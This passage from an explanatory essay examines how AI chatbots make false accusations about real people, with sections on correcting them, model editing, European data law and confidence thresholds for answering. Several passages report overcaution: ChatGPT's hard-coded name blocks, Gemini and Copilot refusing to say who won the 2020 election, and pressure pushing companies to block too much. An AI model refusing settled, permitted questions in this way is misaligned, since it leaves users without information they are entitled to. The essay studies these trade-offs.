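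This rule fails when the search finds only one candidate. The other Maren Oldcastle's conviction made the news, while the physiotherapist may have no web page. The search then returns only the convicted person, and the model includes the conviction in its answer to the patient. The model therefore has to compare details before making any accusation, even if the name seems unique.

Developers have had little incentive to train models to ask for clarification. OpenAI notes that the usual tests give no credit for doing so. OpenAI's own theory also leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't mentioned.

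### Ashley MacIsaac's case against Google

Conflation can also harm public figures. Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, had received years of salacious coverage for his views and stage antics, according to the National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). In December 2025 he learned that a Google AI Overview had described him as a sex offender. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reported that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, had confronted him with the text and cancelled one of his concerts. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

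MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. He claimed that the overview falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. The software is believed to have confused him with another person in Atlantic Canada who has the same surname, according to the news summary *Lawsuit Filed Against Google Over False AI-Generated Content*, which doesn't give its source for this.

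He ended the suit on July 29, before any court had ruled on the claims. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that neither he nor Google immediately responded to requests for comment, so it is unclear whether they settled.

His fame would have mattered less in court than in the United States, because Canada's Supreme Court refused to adopt the actual malice rule in *Hill v. Church of Scientology* (1995). It mattered more outside court, where newspapers across the country reported that the accusation was false, the kind of rebuttal the *Gertz* justices had in mind. But those reports came after he had lost the concert, and he only found out about the accusation because the organisers showed him the text. If they had booked another musician without telling him why, he would have been in no better position than Oldcastle.

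### The same accusation about a senator and a schoolteacher

Suppose a model is about to tell one user that a US senator stole $40,000 from a children's charity while she was its treasurer, and in another conversation it is about to say the same of a schoolteacher. Both women have been treasurers of such a charity, and neither stole anything.

The model searches and finds no report of a theft in either case. As with a reported death, the lack of news coverage is much stronger evidence of innocence for the famous person than for the private one. Suppose that one treasurer in 1,000 steals, and that the press would report 99% of thefts by senators but only 20% of thefts by teachers. An empty search then lowers the chance that the senator is guilty from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, but lowers the teacher's only to about one in 1,250. The model should not accuse either person. It can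 add that a theft by a senator would almost certainly have made the news, but about the teacher it can say only that it found nothing.

If the model made the accusation anyway, voters could compare the claim about the senator with years of coverage, and her staff might hear of it and complain. A head teacher choosing between the teacher and another applicant might read the claim about her, hire the other applicant and never explain why. Under American law, the teacher would find it easier than the senator to win a lawsuit, but she can't sue over an answer she never hears about.

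Now suppose the search finds one newspaper report that prosecutors have charged a woman of that name with the theft. If she is the senator, the report will almost certainly identify her by her office, and many other outlets will have covered the charge and printed her denial, so the model can report both the charge and the denial. For the teacher, the model has to check that the school or town matches, look for a later report that prosecutors dropped the case, and consider whether the user has a good reason to ask, as a charity about to make her its treasurer would and a curious neighbour would not. Wikipedia's editors would lean towards leaving the charge against the teacher out.

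American law is more lenient towards false statements about the senator so that people aren't afraid to criticise officials. That is a weak reason for a model not to search for reports that she was charged. The search takes seconds, and if she had been charged, it would have found them.

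## Correction: what a person can demand after a false statement

Some false accusations will get past any check, and the people accused will want them corrected. A newspaper can change the article and print a correction, but a chatbot company has to change what its model will write in future, because the model writes every answer afresh.

Suppose Maren Oldcastle learns that a chatbot has told a patient about a suspension that never happened. For a full correction, the chatbot would have to stop making the claim in any wording, and the patient would have to learn that it was false.

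Researchers who change what models state as fact use a similar definition. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new fact in reply to the original question. The model's answers to rephrased questions, and to questions that depend on the fact, must also agree with it, while its answers about unrelated matters must stay the same. So the chatbot should not name Oldcastle when someone asks which local physiotherapists have been in trouble with the board, but it could still report the other Maren Oldcastle's conviction for tax fraud.

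The definition leaves out the people who have already read the false answer. A chatbot company can often reach them more precisely than a newspaper can, because it may still have the conversation and could add a correction to it. It would have to search private chats for Oldcastle's name, which seems worth doing when the false answer invented a crime, though the search would miss users who had deleted the chat or never signed in.

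A correction is also hard to verify. If a chatbot makes the accusation in one answer out of 50, someone who asks ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it. Before telling Oldcastle that the problem is fixed, the company should ask the model the question many hundreds of times, in different wordings and languages.

### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT wouldn't respond to prompts containing certain names. 404 Media reported that if they typed "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a prompt, ChatGPT replied that it was unable to produce a response and ended the chat. Giving it the name backwards and asking it to read from right to left didn't get around the block. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* also listed Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database,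 a hard-coded filter stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

ChatGPT had generated false accusations against at least two of these people. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. TechSpot reported that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also fabricated a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, a law professor, and cited a Washington Post article in support.

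A name block stops the accusation in any wording that includes the name. It also stops every true statement about the person, so ChatGPT could no longer tell anyone that Hood had exposed the bribery. The block on David Mayer's name also stopped statements about other people with that name, and a user who pasted in a long report that mentioned one of them got no summary. A name block doesn't stop an answer that identifies Hood only by his office and town. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the block covered OpenAI's ChatGPT apps but not the interface through which other companies use its models (Willison, 2024).

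OpenAI has since developed a narrower method, which it described to Canadian privacy regulators. The company can now block specific details about a public figure and leave the rest available, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). This suits a birth date, which people write in only a few ways. But people can word an accusation of theft in many ways, so a filter has to recognise its meaning, and it will sometimes miss the accusation or block a denial of it.

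OpenAI blocks information only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person who asks. That is sensible, since otherwise anyone could have a stranger's details removed, but the company often can't verify this for people with common names. The regulators found that this left gaps in the correction process. People with common names are also the ones a model is most likely to confuse with somebody else.

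### Changing what the model retrieves

If a chatbot found the false claim on a web page, the person can ask the page's owner to correct it, or ask the AI company to exclude the page from searches. Correcting the page is better because it also helps with every other chatbot that uses it. Excluding a whole site removes its accurate pages too. Neither helps if other sites have copied the claim, or if the model generated it without a source.

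Retrieval can still suppress an invented claim by giving the model better information. ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, had murdered two of his sons. It stopped making the accusation after OpenAI changed it to search the web when users ask who someone is, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). OpenAI now uses this method deliberately, and told the Canadian regulators that after a correction request it can nudge the model to search whenever a prompt concerns that person.

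Web search works best for people who have accurate, current pages about them online. The regulators welcomed the search feature but noted that it does not always run, and that the model relies on its training when it doesn't. News coverage of a false claim can also make the problem worse, as it may have done for Starbuck. Articles about Holmen's case mention his name alongside a murder, even though they explain that he didn't commit it.

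Europeans can already ask search engines to remove certain results for their names. In October 2026, a Milan court gave Google until November 15 to let people submit supporting documents with these requests and to start giving understandable reasons when it refuses, according to Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio* (2026). The order covers search results, not chatbots, but AI companies could adopt both rules. Oldcastle could then attach a letter from the licensing board, and if the company still refused, she would know what evidence was missing.

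### Editing the model

Model editing changes a small part of the model itself so that it gives a different answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, explain the usual method with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", which a model correctly completes with "French". Researchers practise by making it answer "English". They first find the part of the sentence that most strongly determines the answer, which is often the end of the name, and the layer of the network where a change there has most effect. They then look for a small change Δ to that layer's weights *W* that minimises

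‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *m*‖,

where *k* is the list of numbers that represents the name as it enters the layer, and *m* is the list that would make the model answer "English". A second term in the formula penalises changes to other answers.

Liu and colleagues tested nine recent editing methods on two small open models and four sets of facts. The methods did very well on the original question. But when the researchers changed the sentence to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models also completed it with "English", with high confidence. The performance of all nine methods dropped sharply on negated sentences like this in all four sets. They also did much worse when the researchers asked whether the edited statement was true or false.

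Another of their experiments is more worrying for someone who has been falsely accused. The researchers edited the models with negative statements, such as that Darrieux's mother language is *not* English. The models then tended to answer "English" when given the positive version of the statement. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit links the name to the final word and largely ignores the words between them. This matters for accusations because correcting one usually means adding "not", rather than replacing one value with another as with a birth date. An edit stating that Oldcastle was not suspended might therefore link her name more closely to a suspension. The researchers did not test accusations, and larger models may behave differently, but a developer should rule this out before using such an edit on a real person.

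Ordinary rephrasing is an easier test, and newer methods do better on it. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains models to reason step by step with the edited fact. The method scored about 10% higher on rephrased questions than a close rival, and more than 80% on facts that came as free text rather than in a fixed format. At 80%, one answer in five would still be wrong, which is too many if the answer is that somebody killed his children. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which carefully written prompts made edited models return to what they had originally learned.

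A more basic limitation is that editing replaces a fact the model has learned. If a chatbot invented Oldcastle's suspension from general patterns in text about health workers, there may be no such fact. After the edit, the chatbot could invent a malpractice suit instead.

In a variant called in-context editing, software adds the correction to the prompt whenever a relevant question arrives, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A company can easily inspect and withdraw such corrections, but they work only if the software detects that the question is about Oldcastle.

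### Retraining

The most thorough option is to train a new model without the offending text. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can't currently remove a person's data from an existing model, because training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights and leaves no separate copy of the data to delete. Instead, the company blocks the data in ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of future training.

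A company has to find a person's data before it can filter it out. The Irish regulator's record of a settled complaint shows how difficult this is (Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022*, 2025). In 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index of the training data by person, and that searching for a unique identifier, such as an email address, would not find every mention. It searched for the person's address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training.

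Filtering can remove the blogger's lie about Oldcastle and the painkillers from the training text, but it can't remove a claim the model made up. It may still make such inventions less common. OpenAI has built a tool that masks names and other identifying details in training text, so future models should know less about private people. They may decline to answer questions about someone whose name is completely unfamiliar, but if traces of the name remain, they could still have the slight familiarity that seems to encourage invention.

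Companies also replace their models often, and a correction to one model does not automatically carry over to the next. They should turn every past complaint into a test and run it before each release. Until model editing improves, the most dependable correction is probably to make the model search before it answers and to filter each answer for the disputed claim rather than the person's name.

### What European law lets a person demand

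The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to keep this data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. A person can demand that inaccurate data be corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. The right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression and information, so a politician can't use it to remove accurate reports of a scandal.

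These rights cover much more than defamation law does. The person doesn't have to show fault, publication or harm to their reputation, so a wrong birthday is enough. The GDPR also requires an organisation that corrects or erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Read literally, this rule would require telling the patient who received the false answer about Oldcastle.

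The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two GDPR complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct the date, and said that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

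The second complaint, in March 2025, was Holmen's. He had asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" According to Fortune (2025), the answer gave the ages of the sons he had supposedly murdered as 7 and 10 and added that he had tried to murder a third. It also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, so anyone who knew him would have recognised him. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model to stop it producing inaccurate results.

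OpenAI's general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is unlikely to be a defence. noyb argues that a company can't avoid a duty of accuracy by announcing that it fails to meet that duty. In May 2024, a European task force of data protection authorities took a similar view, which it described as preliminary. It found OpenAI's transparency measures useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in PYMNTS's *European Data Protection Authorities to Investigate OpenAI’s ChatGPT*.

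### Does a model store personal data?

How much a company has to correct depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, blocking Schrems's wrong birthday still leaves the company holding inaccurate data, and it may have to change or retrain the model. If it doesn't, the law applies only to the answers, and a reliable block might be enough.

noyb takes the first position and argues that the GDPR covers data a company keeps internally as much as data it shares. OpenAI stresses that its models hold no copies of the text they learned from. Hamburg's data protection authority supported the second position in a 2024 discussion paper, which argued that language models do not store personal data, although people keep their rights over the outputs. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, declined to adopt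 a general answer. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to get that data out of it, and regulators must judge this case by case.

The Board's test works well for memorised facts but badly for inventions. If a model gives the same birthday every time, it makes little practical difference whether the date is stored in a table or in a pattern of weights. But if a model makes up a murder for one answer, the false claim was probably not in the model beforehand in any form that somebody could find and correct. Changing the model may still be the best way to prevent such answers, but that is different from rectifying a stored record.

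Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, ask whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data in the first place. They argue that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that test, the answer about Holmen clearly qualifies, because it presented the murders as fact and included his full name and true details of his life.

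### Decisions so far

Neither noyb complaint has led to a decision. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commission its lead regulator, and both complaints ended up with that regulator. The first was still pending after two years and five months, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's list of its cases. Holmen's was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after he filed it, according to noyb's case log.

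Italy's data protection authority issued the only fine, €15 million against OpenAI, in late 2024. Its grounds included training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court had not yet published its reasons, so it was unclear whether it rejected the findings or only the fine. No other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period by then.

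Regulators have achieved more through pressure. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and one condition for lifting the ban was that OpenAI give people a way to have their data corrected or erased. In May 2026, federal and provincial regulators in Canada found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct what ChatGPT said about them. All but Quebec's also found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules, although British Columbia's rules applied only in some situations. Canada's federal law requires data to be as accurate as its purpose requires, so a model that helps a landlord choose tenants must be more accurate than one that helps with a wedding speech. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised further changes and quarterly reports. The findings concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already retired.

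Courts can be much faster than data protection authorities. The Munich publishers won their injunction against Google about four months after the first false overview appeared, while Holmen has waited five times as long. Under an injunction, the company must also find a technical method that works, and it is fined if the claim returns. But the publishers had to hire lawyers, while a complaint to a data protection authority is free.

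### Liability after notice

American law gives Oldcastle no general right to have a chatbot's answers corrected. But if ignoring a notice can amount to actual malice, as Volokh argues, companies have a strong reason to correct false accusations. In *Large Libel Models?*, he proposes that they set up "notice-and-blocking" systems, loosely modelled on the copyright procedure in which a website avoids liability for an infringing upload by promptly removing it after the copyright owner reports it.

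Starbuck and Keene both rely on notices of false claims in their suits against Google. Volokh's proposal would require little of the company in advance, but the company would have to act once it could no longer claim not to know about a false statement.

Such a system could easily lead companies to block too much. Suppose a notice has only a 5% chance of being right, and ignoring a correct one would cost the company $100,000 on average. Ignoring the notice has an expected cost of $5,000, while blocking one claim about one person costs almost nothing. A company that considers only its own costs will block the claim, although 19 out of 20 such notices are wrong. Techdirt described ChatGPT's name blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. Copyright law has a partial safeguard, because the person who uploaded the material can object to its removal. A chatbot's answer has no uploader, and users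 can't object to the loss of information they never saw.

People with something to hide would also send false notices. A physiotherapist whom the board did suspend could report the suspension as invented. Checking for a source is a good defence, since the board's register will show the suspension. If the company keeps every disputed claim that a reliable source supports and blocks the rest, a dishonest notice can remove only claims that Wikipedia's editors would have left out anyway. The company should also tell the sender why it refused, as the Milan court required of Google. But checking takes staff time, and fear of lawsuits would push companies to skip it.

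In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh accepts that allowing lawsuits would bring many more claims, both sound and unsound. In *The First Stab Theory*, he considers what may be the best argument for protecting the companies altogether, which is that a chatbot's answer can be a valuable first stab at research that the user then continues. This fits a journalist checking a tip, but a patient who is choosing between two physiotherapists and reads something false about one will probably call the other without checking further.

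Volokh's proposal does least for people who don't know that a chatbot generates false statements about them. Holmen discovered the accusation only because he asked ChatGPT about himself. Oldcastle would have to repeatedly question every major chatbot and send a separate notice to each company whose model generated an accusation against her. A shared register of disputed claims would save her some of this work, but it would also collect false accusations about thousands of people in one place. The patient who prompted the first answer would already have gone elsewhere, even if every company responded within an hour.

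## Confidence: when a model should answer and when it should decline

A correction comes too late for the first reader, so a model needs a way to decide before it answers whether its evidence is good enough. The three verification standards describe that evidence in words, but a developer also needs numbers to train and test a model.

### A threshold for each kind of claim

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and declining scores 0. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, its average score is

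*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If *c* is 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A wrong birthplace rarely does much damage, so *c* might be 3. The model should then name Maren Oldcastle's birthplace only if it is more than 75% sure. She could lose the practice if the model falsely claimed that a court had convicted her of a crime. If *c* is 500 for that claim, the model should make it only if it is more than about 99.8% sure.

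Both values are illustrative, but people can argue about them more easily if they think of *c* as an exchange rate. Setting *c* at 500 means accepting one false conviction only in return for at least 500 true ones. Someone who finds that too strict might propose 50, which lowers the threshold to 98%.

The model should apply the rule to each claim separately. If it is 90% sure of Oldcastle's birthplace and 95% sure that she has a conviction, it should give the birthplace and leave out the conviction. It can also make a claim less specific until it is sure enough, for example by naming the state she was born in but not the town.

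### How much evidence a conviction needs

The threshold is useful only if a developer can tell what evidence meets it. Suppose that out of 100,000 physiotherapists, 100 have a criminal conviction, and web searches would find news reports about 80 of them. Suppose also that 1% of the other 99,900 share a name with someone whose conviction made the news. Searching for any of those 999 people would also find a report, but about the wrong person.

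If a search for "Maren Oldcastle" finds a report of a conviction and only the name matches, the chance that the report is about the physiotherapist is 80 out of 1,079, or 7%. If the town also matches, and one namesake in 200 would match by chance, about five false matches remain and the chance rises to 94%. That is high enough to state a birthplace but far too low to state a conviction. If the occupation matches too, and one in 50 of the remaining namesakes would match by chance, the chance rises to 99.9%, just over the threshold for stating a conviction.

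Even then, the report may be wrong. If newspapers got one such conviction in 200 wrong, a single report could justify at most 99.5% confidence. Higher confidence would require the court record or a second source that didn't copy the first. The model could also make the narrower claim that the local paper reported a conviction, which would be true even if the report were wrong. But a patient would probably react to both claims in much the same way, so a developer shouldn't set a much lower *c* for the narrower one.

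### Why the confidence has to be calibrated

The rule works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model reports 100 criminal convictions and is 99.9% sure of each, but only 95 are real. With *c* at 500, it gains 95 points for those and loses 2,500 for the other five, so it should have declined every time.

Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated models, but later training can weaken that calibration. OpenAI's paper on hallucination reprints a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards good answers. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before that stage and less so afterwards.

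Calibration is also hard to test at such high levels of confidence. To show with 95% certainty that a model is right at least 99.8% of the time when it reports a criminal conviction, a tester would need about 1,500 such reports in a row without a mistake. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on the model's confidence for accusations, especially since a model can answer when it should decline just because a name is familiar. It is safer to have software count the matching details, as in the news report example.

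### Who should set the cost of an error

The user, the company and the person named would each choose a different *c*. A patient who reads a false accusation about Oldcastle loses little by choosing another physiotherapist, so the patient would probably choose a low value. Oldcastle would suffer most of the harm, but she has no say in the patient's conversation with a chatbot. The company will care about that harm mainly if she can sue or embarrass it.

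OpenAI's researchers write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that improving a model in one respect, such as safety, can make it worse in another, such as accuracy, and that no framework exists for managing these trade-offs.

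An exact figure may be impractical, but a developer could publish rough confidence thresholds for harmless facts, embarrassing claims and accusations of crime. Courts and regulators could then object if the threshold for accusations is too low. Users could ask for more caution but not less, because mistakes would harm the person described rather than the user.

### Why tests teach models to guess

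Most tests of language models set *c* at zero. A correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing is never worse than declining, however unsure the model is. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while a model that declines has none.

OpenAI's researchers argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate after developers have trained them not to. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher on most leaderboards, and developers want their models to rank high. The researchers checked ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower under its grading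 guide than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

The paper proposes adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the same rule as before, but starting from the threshold instead of the penalty. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Some national exams in India also penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

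No single model can do best at every penalty for wrong answers without being told the penalty. If the instruction states it, one well-calibrated model can answer more readily when the penalty requires 50% confidence than when it requires 90%. The researchers also want the penalty included in the main tests that developers compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

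This proposal would help with wrong birthplaces more than with false claims about criminal convictions. The researchers concede that their framework doesn't distinguish between errors of different magnitude. A test with one penalty for all questions would teach a model to be equally careful about Oldcastle's birthplace and her criminal record. A developer could solve this by stating a high penalty for every question that could lead the model to accuse someone.

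### SimpleQA

OpenAI compared two of its smaller 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the results show how much the scoring matters. The last three columns below apply different values of *c* to those results, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, *c* = 0 | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
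| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, o4-mini would beat gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points. But that lead came with 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

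Still, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered too many questions. Only 46% of its answers were right, so with a penalty of 1 or more for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question. Both models are old, and SimpleQA covers many subjects besides people. But the comparison shows that a developer can remove most of a model's errors without losing many correct answers, because most of o4-mini's extra guesses were wrong.

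### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that does penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *c* is 1 and declining leaves the score unchanged. When the test came out, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

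Models have improved a great deal since then. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a score of 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and left the other 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

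Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Most people would take it to be the share of answers that are false. The company defines it as

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted),

which leaves out the correct answers altogether. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. For Fable 5.2 that works out at about 12 in 21, or 57%, although only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

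This definition can make a better model look worse. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9% of questions it didn't fully answer and still got the same 12% wrong, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%.

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions, is next at 8%. It may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. In OpenAI's example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

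Which model is best depends on the penalty *c*. Compare Fable 5.2 with an imaginary model that gets 50% right and 2% wrong and declines the rest. Fable 5.2 scores higher at a penalty of 1, by 67 to 48, but lower at any penalty above about 3. Above about 6.6, it would score higher if it declined every question. A developer could use Fable 5.2 for general questions and still want a model that declines far more often for questions about criminal records.

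In September, Artificial Analysis included this test among the ten in its main index, so a model that guessed too often could drop in the overall ranking. This is a small step towards what OpenAI's researchers asked for. But the questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, not the lives of private people, so a model that declines appropriately on contract law may not do so when asked about Oldcastle.

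### What companies tell their models about people

The rules that companies publish for their models separate accuracy, which is whether a claim about a real person is likely to be true, from privacy, which is whether the model should disclose it even if it is. Being certain of Oldcastle's home address doesn't justify giving it to a stranger, while her suspension, if it happened, may be on a public register and therefore not private. A rule against defamation would combine accuracy with harm by requiring more evidence for damaging claims than for harmless ones.

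OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it last revised on October 29, 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The document now groups the rules under five values. One of these, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An August revision, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This applies to questions like "Why did the board suspend Maren Oldcastle?", which ask the model to explain something that never happened.

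In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. One criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025), had a detailed privacy rule. Models were not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was somewhere online. For public figures, models could give information that was generally public and unlikely to cause harm. They were to cite sources for personal data where possible, which is close to Wikipedia's rule, although "where possible" allows a large exception. Models could still reformat a document the user supplied, such as an alumni directory with phone numbers.

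The same version listed "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors a model might make. To limit such errors, it recommended expressing uncertainty and trying to avoid factual mistakes. It did not specify how much evidence an accusation requires, so a model could follow this advice just by writing that Oldcastle "may" have a conviction.

OpenAI also gives privacy more authority than accuracy. Neither users nor developers could override its privacy rule, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness is a default that explicit instructions can override. This suits fiction and debating practice, but a user who tells a model to treat a rumour about Oldcastle as fact is giving up a rule that protects Oldcastle. A better default would let users switch off truthfulness about themselves and invented people, and require a clear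 label when the subject is another real person. OpenAI adds that the Model Spec is partly a target and that its models do not yet fully follow it.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it asks the model to be calibrated, to acknowledge when it lacks knowledge, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It lists individual privacy among many values for Claude to weigh, and it treats excessive caution as a real drawback. The threshold rule depends on calibration, but the constitution doesn't set a value of *c* for accusations either.

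In an early version of its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google instructed the model to avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. The list didn't include reputation, though a false accusation can easily lead to someone losing a job. Google's separate policy on prohibited uses forbids violating other people's privacy rights, but it governs what users do with the product, not how confident the model must be before it answers.

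### What people lose when a model declines

Declining to answer can do harm, even though the threshold rule gives it a score of 0. A tenant who can't find out that the city fined a landlord for broken heating may sign the lease. A voter may not learn that prosecutors have charged the mayor, and a patient may make an appointment with a physiotherapist whose licence the board has suspended.

A developer can include these losses by giving some true answers more than 1 point. If a correct answer is worth *g*, the model should answer when

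*p* > *c*/(*g* + *c*).

If *c* stays at 500, raising *g*, the value of correctly reporting a conviction, to 10 points lowers the threshold from 99.8% to 98%. That might be right for a patient whose physiotherapist has been convicted of assaulting patients. But it also means accepting one false report of a conviction for every 50 true ones, so a developer shouldn't raise *g* merely because the user seems eager to know.

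Declining also helps powerful people more than others. They have more true and damaging information to hide, and they can deny all of it and pay lawyers to send letters. If a model declines whenever somebody disputes a claim, a senator can remove a well-documented scandal from its answers by disputing it. Wikipedia's practice of reporting both the accusation and the denial would prevent this, but companies have little reason of their own to resist demands to remove claims, as ChatGPT's name blocks suggest.

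A reporter might ask a model to check 30 members of a charity's board for convictions. If the model leaves out two it isn't sure about without saying so, the reporter will assume all 30 have clean records. If it instead discusses 29 freely and answers "I can't talk about that" about the other, the reporter will suspect that person of something. It would be better for the model to use the same wording for everyone, state which records it searched, and link to the ones it couldn't search.

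With a link to an official record, the user loses much less when the model declines to answer. If the model is only 94% sure that Oldcastle is the person in a news report, it can leave the report out and send the patient to the licensing board's register. The patient gets a reliable answer about Oldcastle's licence, and the model accuses nobody. This works for licences, court cases and company directorships in places with searchable public records. It works much less well for a landlord's reputation among former tenants, which nobody records officially.

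Some evidence suggests that models have declined too often when asked about real people. WIRED reported in June 2024 that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not say who won the 2020 US presidential election. In March 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes refused to name the sitting president and vice president. Google had deliberately restricted election questions, so Gemini's refusals came from a broad rule about politics rather than doubt about the facts. A rule based on confidence would have allowed both models to answer, because these facts are well established.

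The 2025 Model Spec gave further examples of refusals that OpenAI marked as violations, such as withholding the office phone number of Toronto's mayor on privacy grounds and refusing to list estate agents in Plano, Texas. OpenAI says it chooses examples near important decision boundaries, which suggests that models could plausibly get these cases wrong but doesn't show how often they did.

Neither the news reports nor the examples give an error rate for current models. To measure one, a tester could match each of several hundred health workers whom licensing boards have suspended with a colleague in the same town who has a clean record, then ask a model about all of them. The results would show that a model that declined every question made no false accusations but missed every real suspension.

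## Legal, encyclopedic and newsroom standards applied to the same cases

A fair comparison of verification standards has to count the true statements each standard blocks as well as the false ones, because a model that never answers would make no false accusations.

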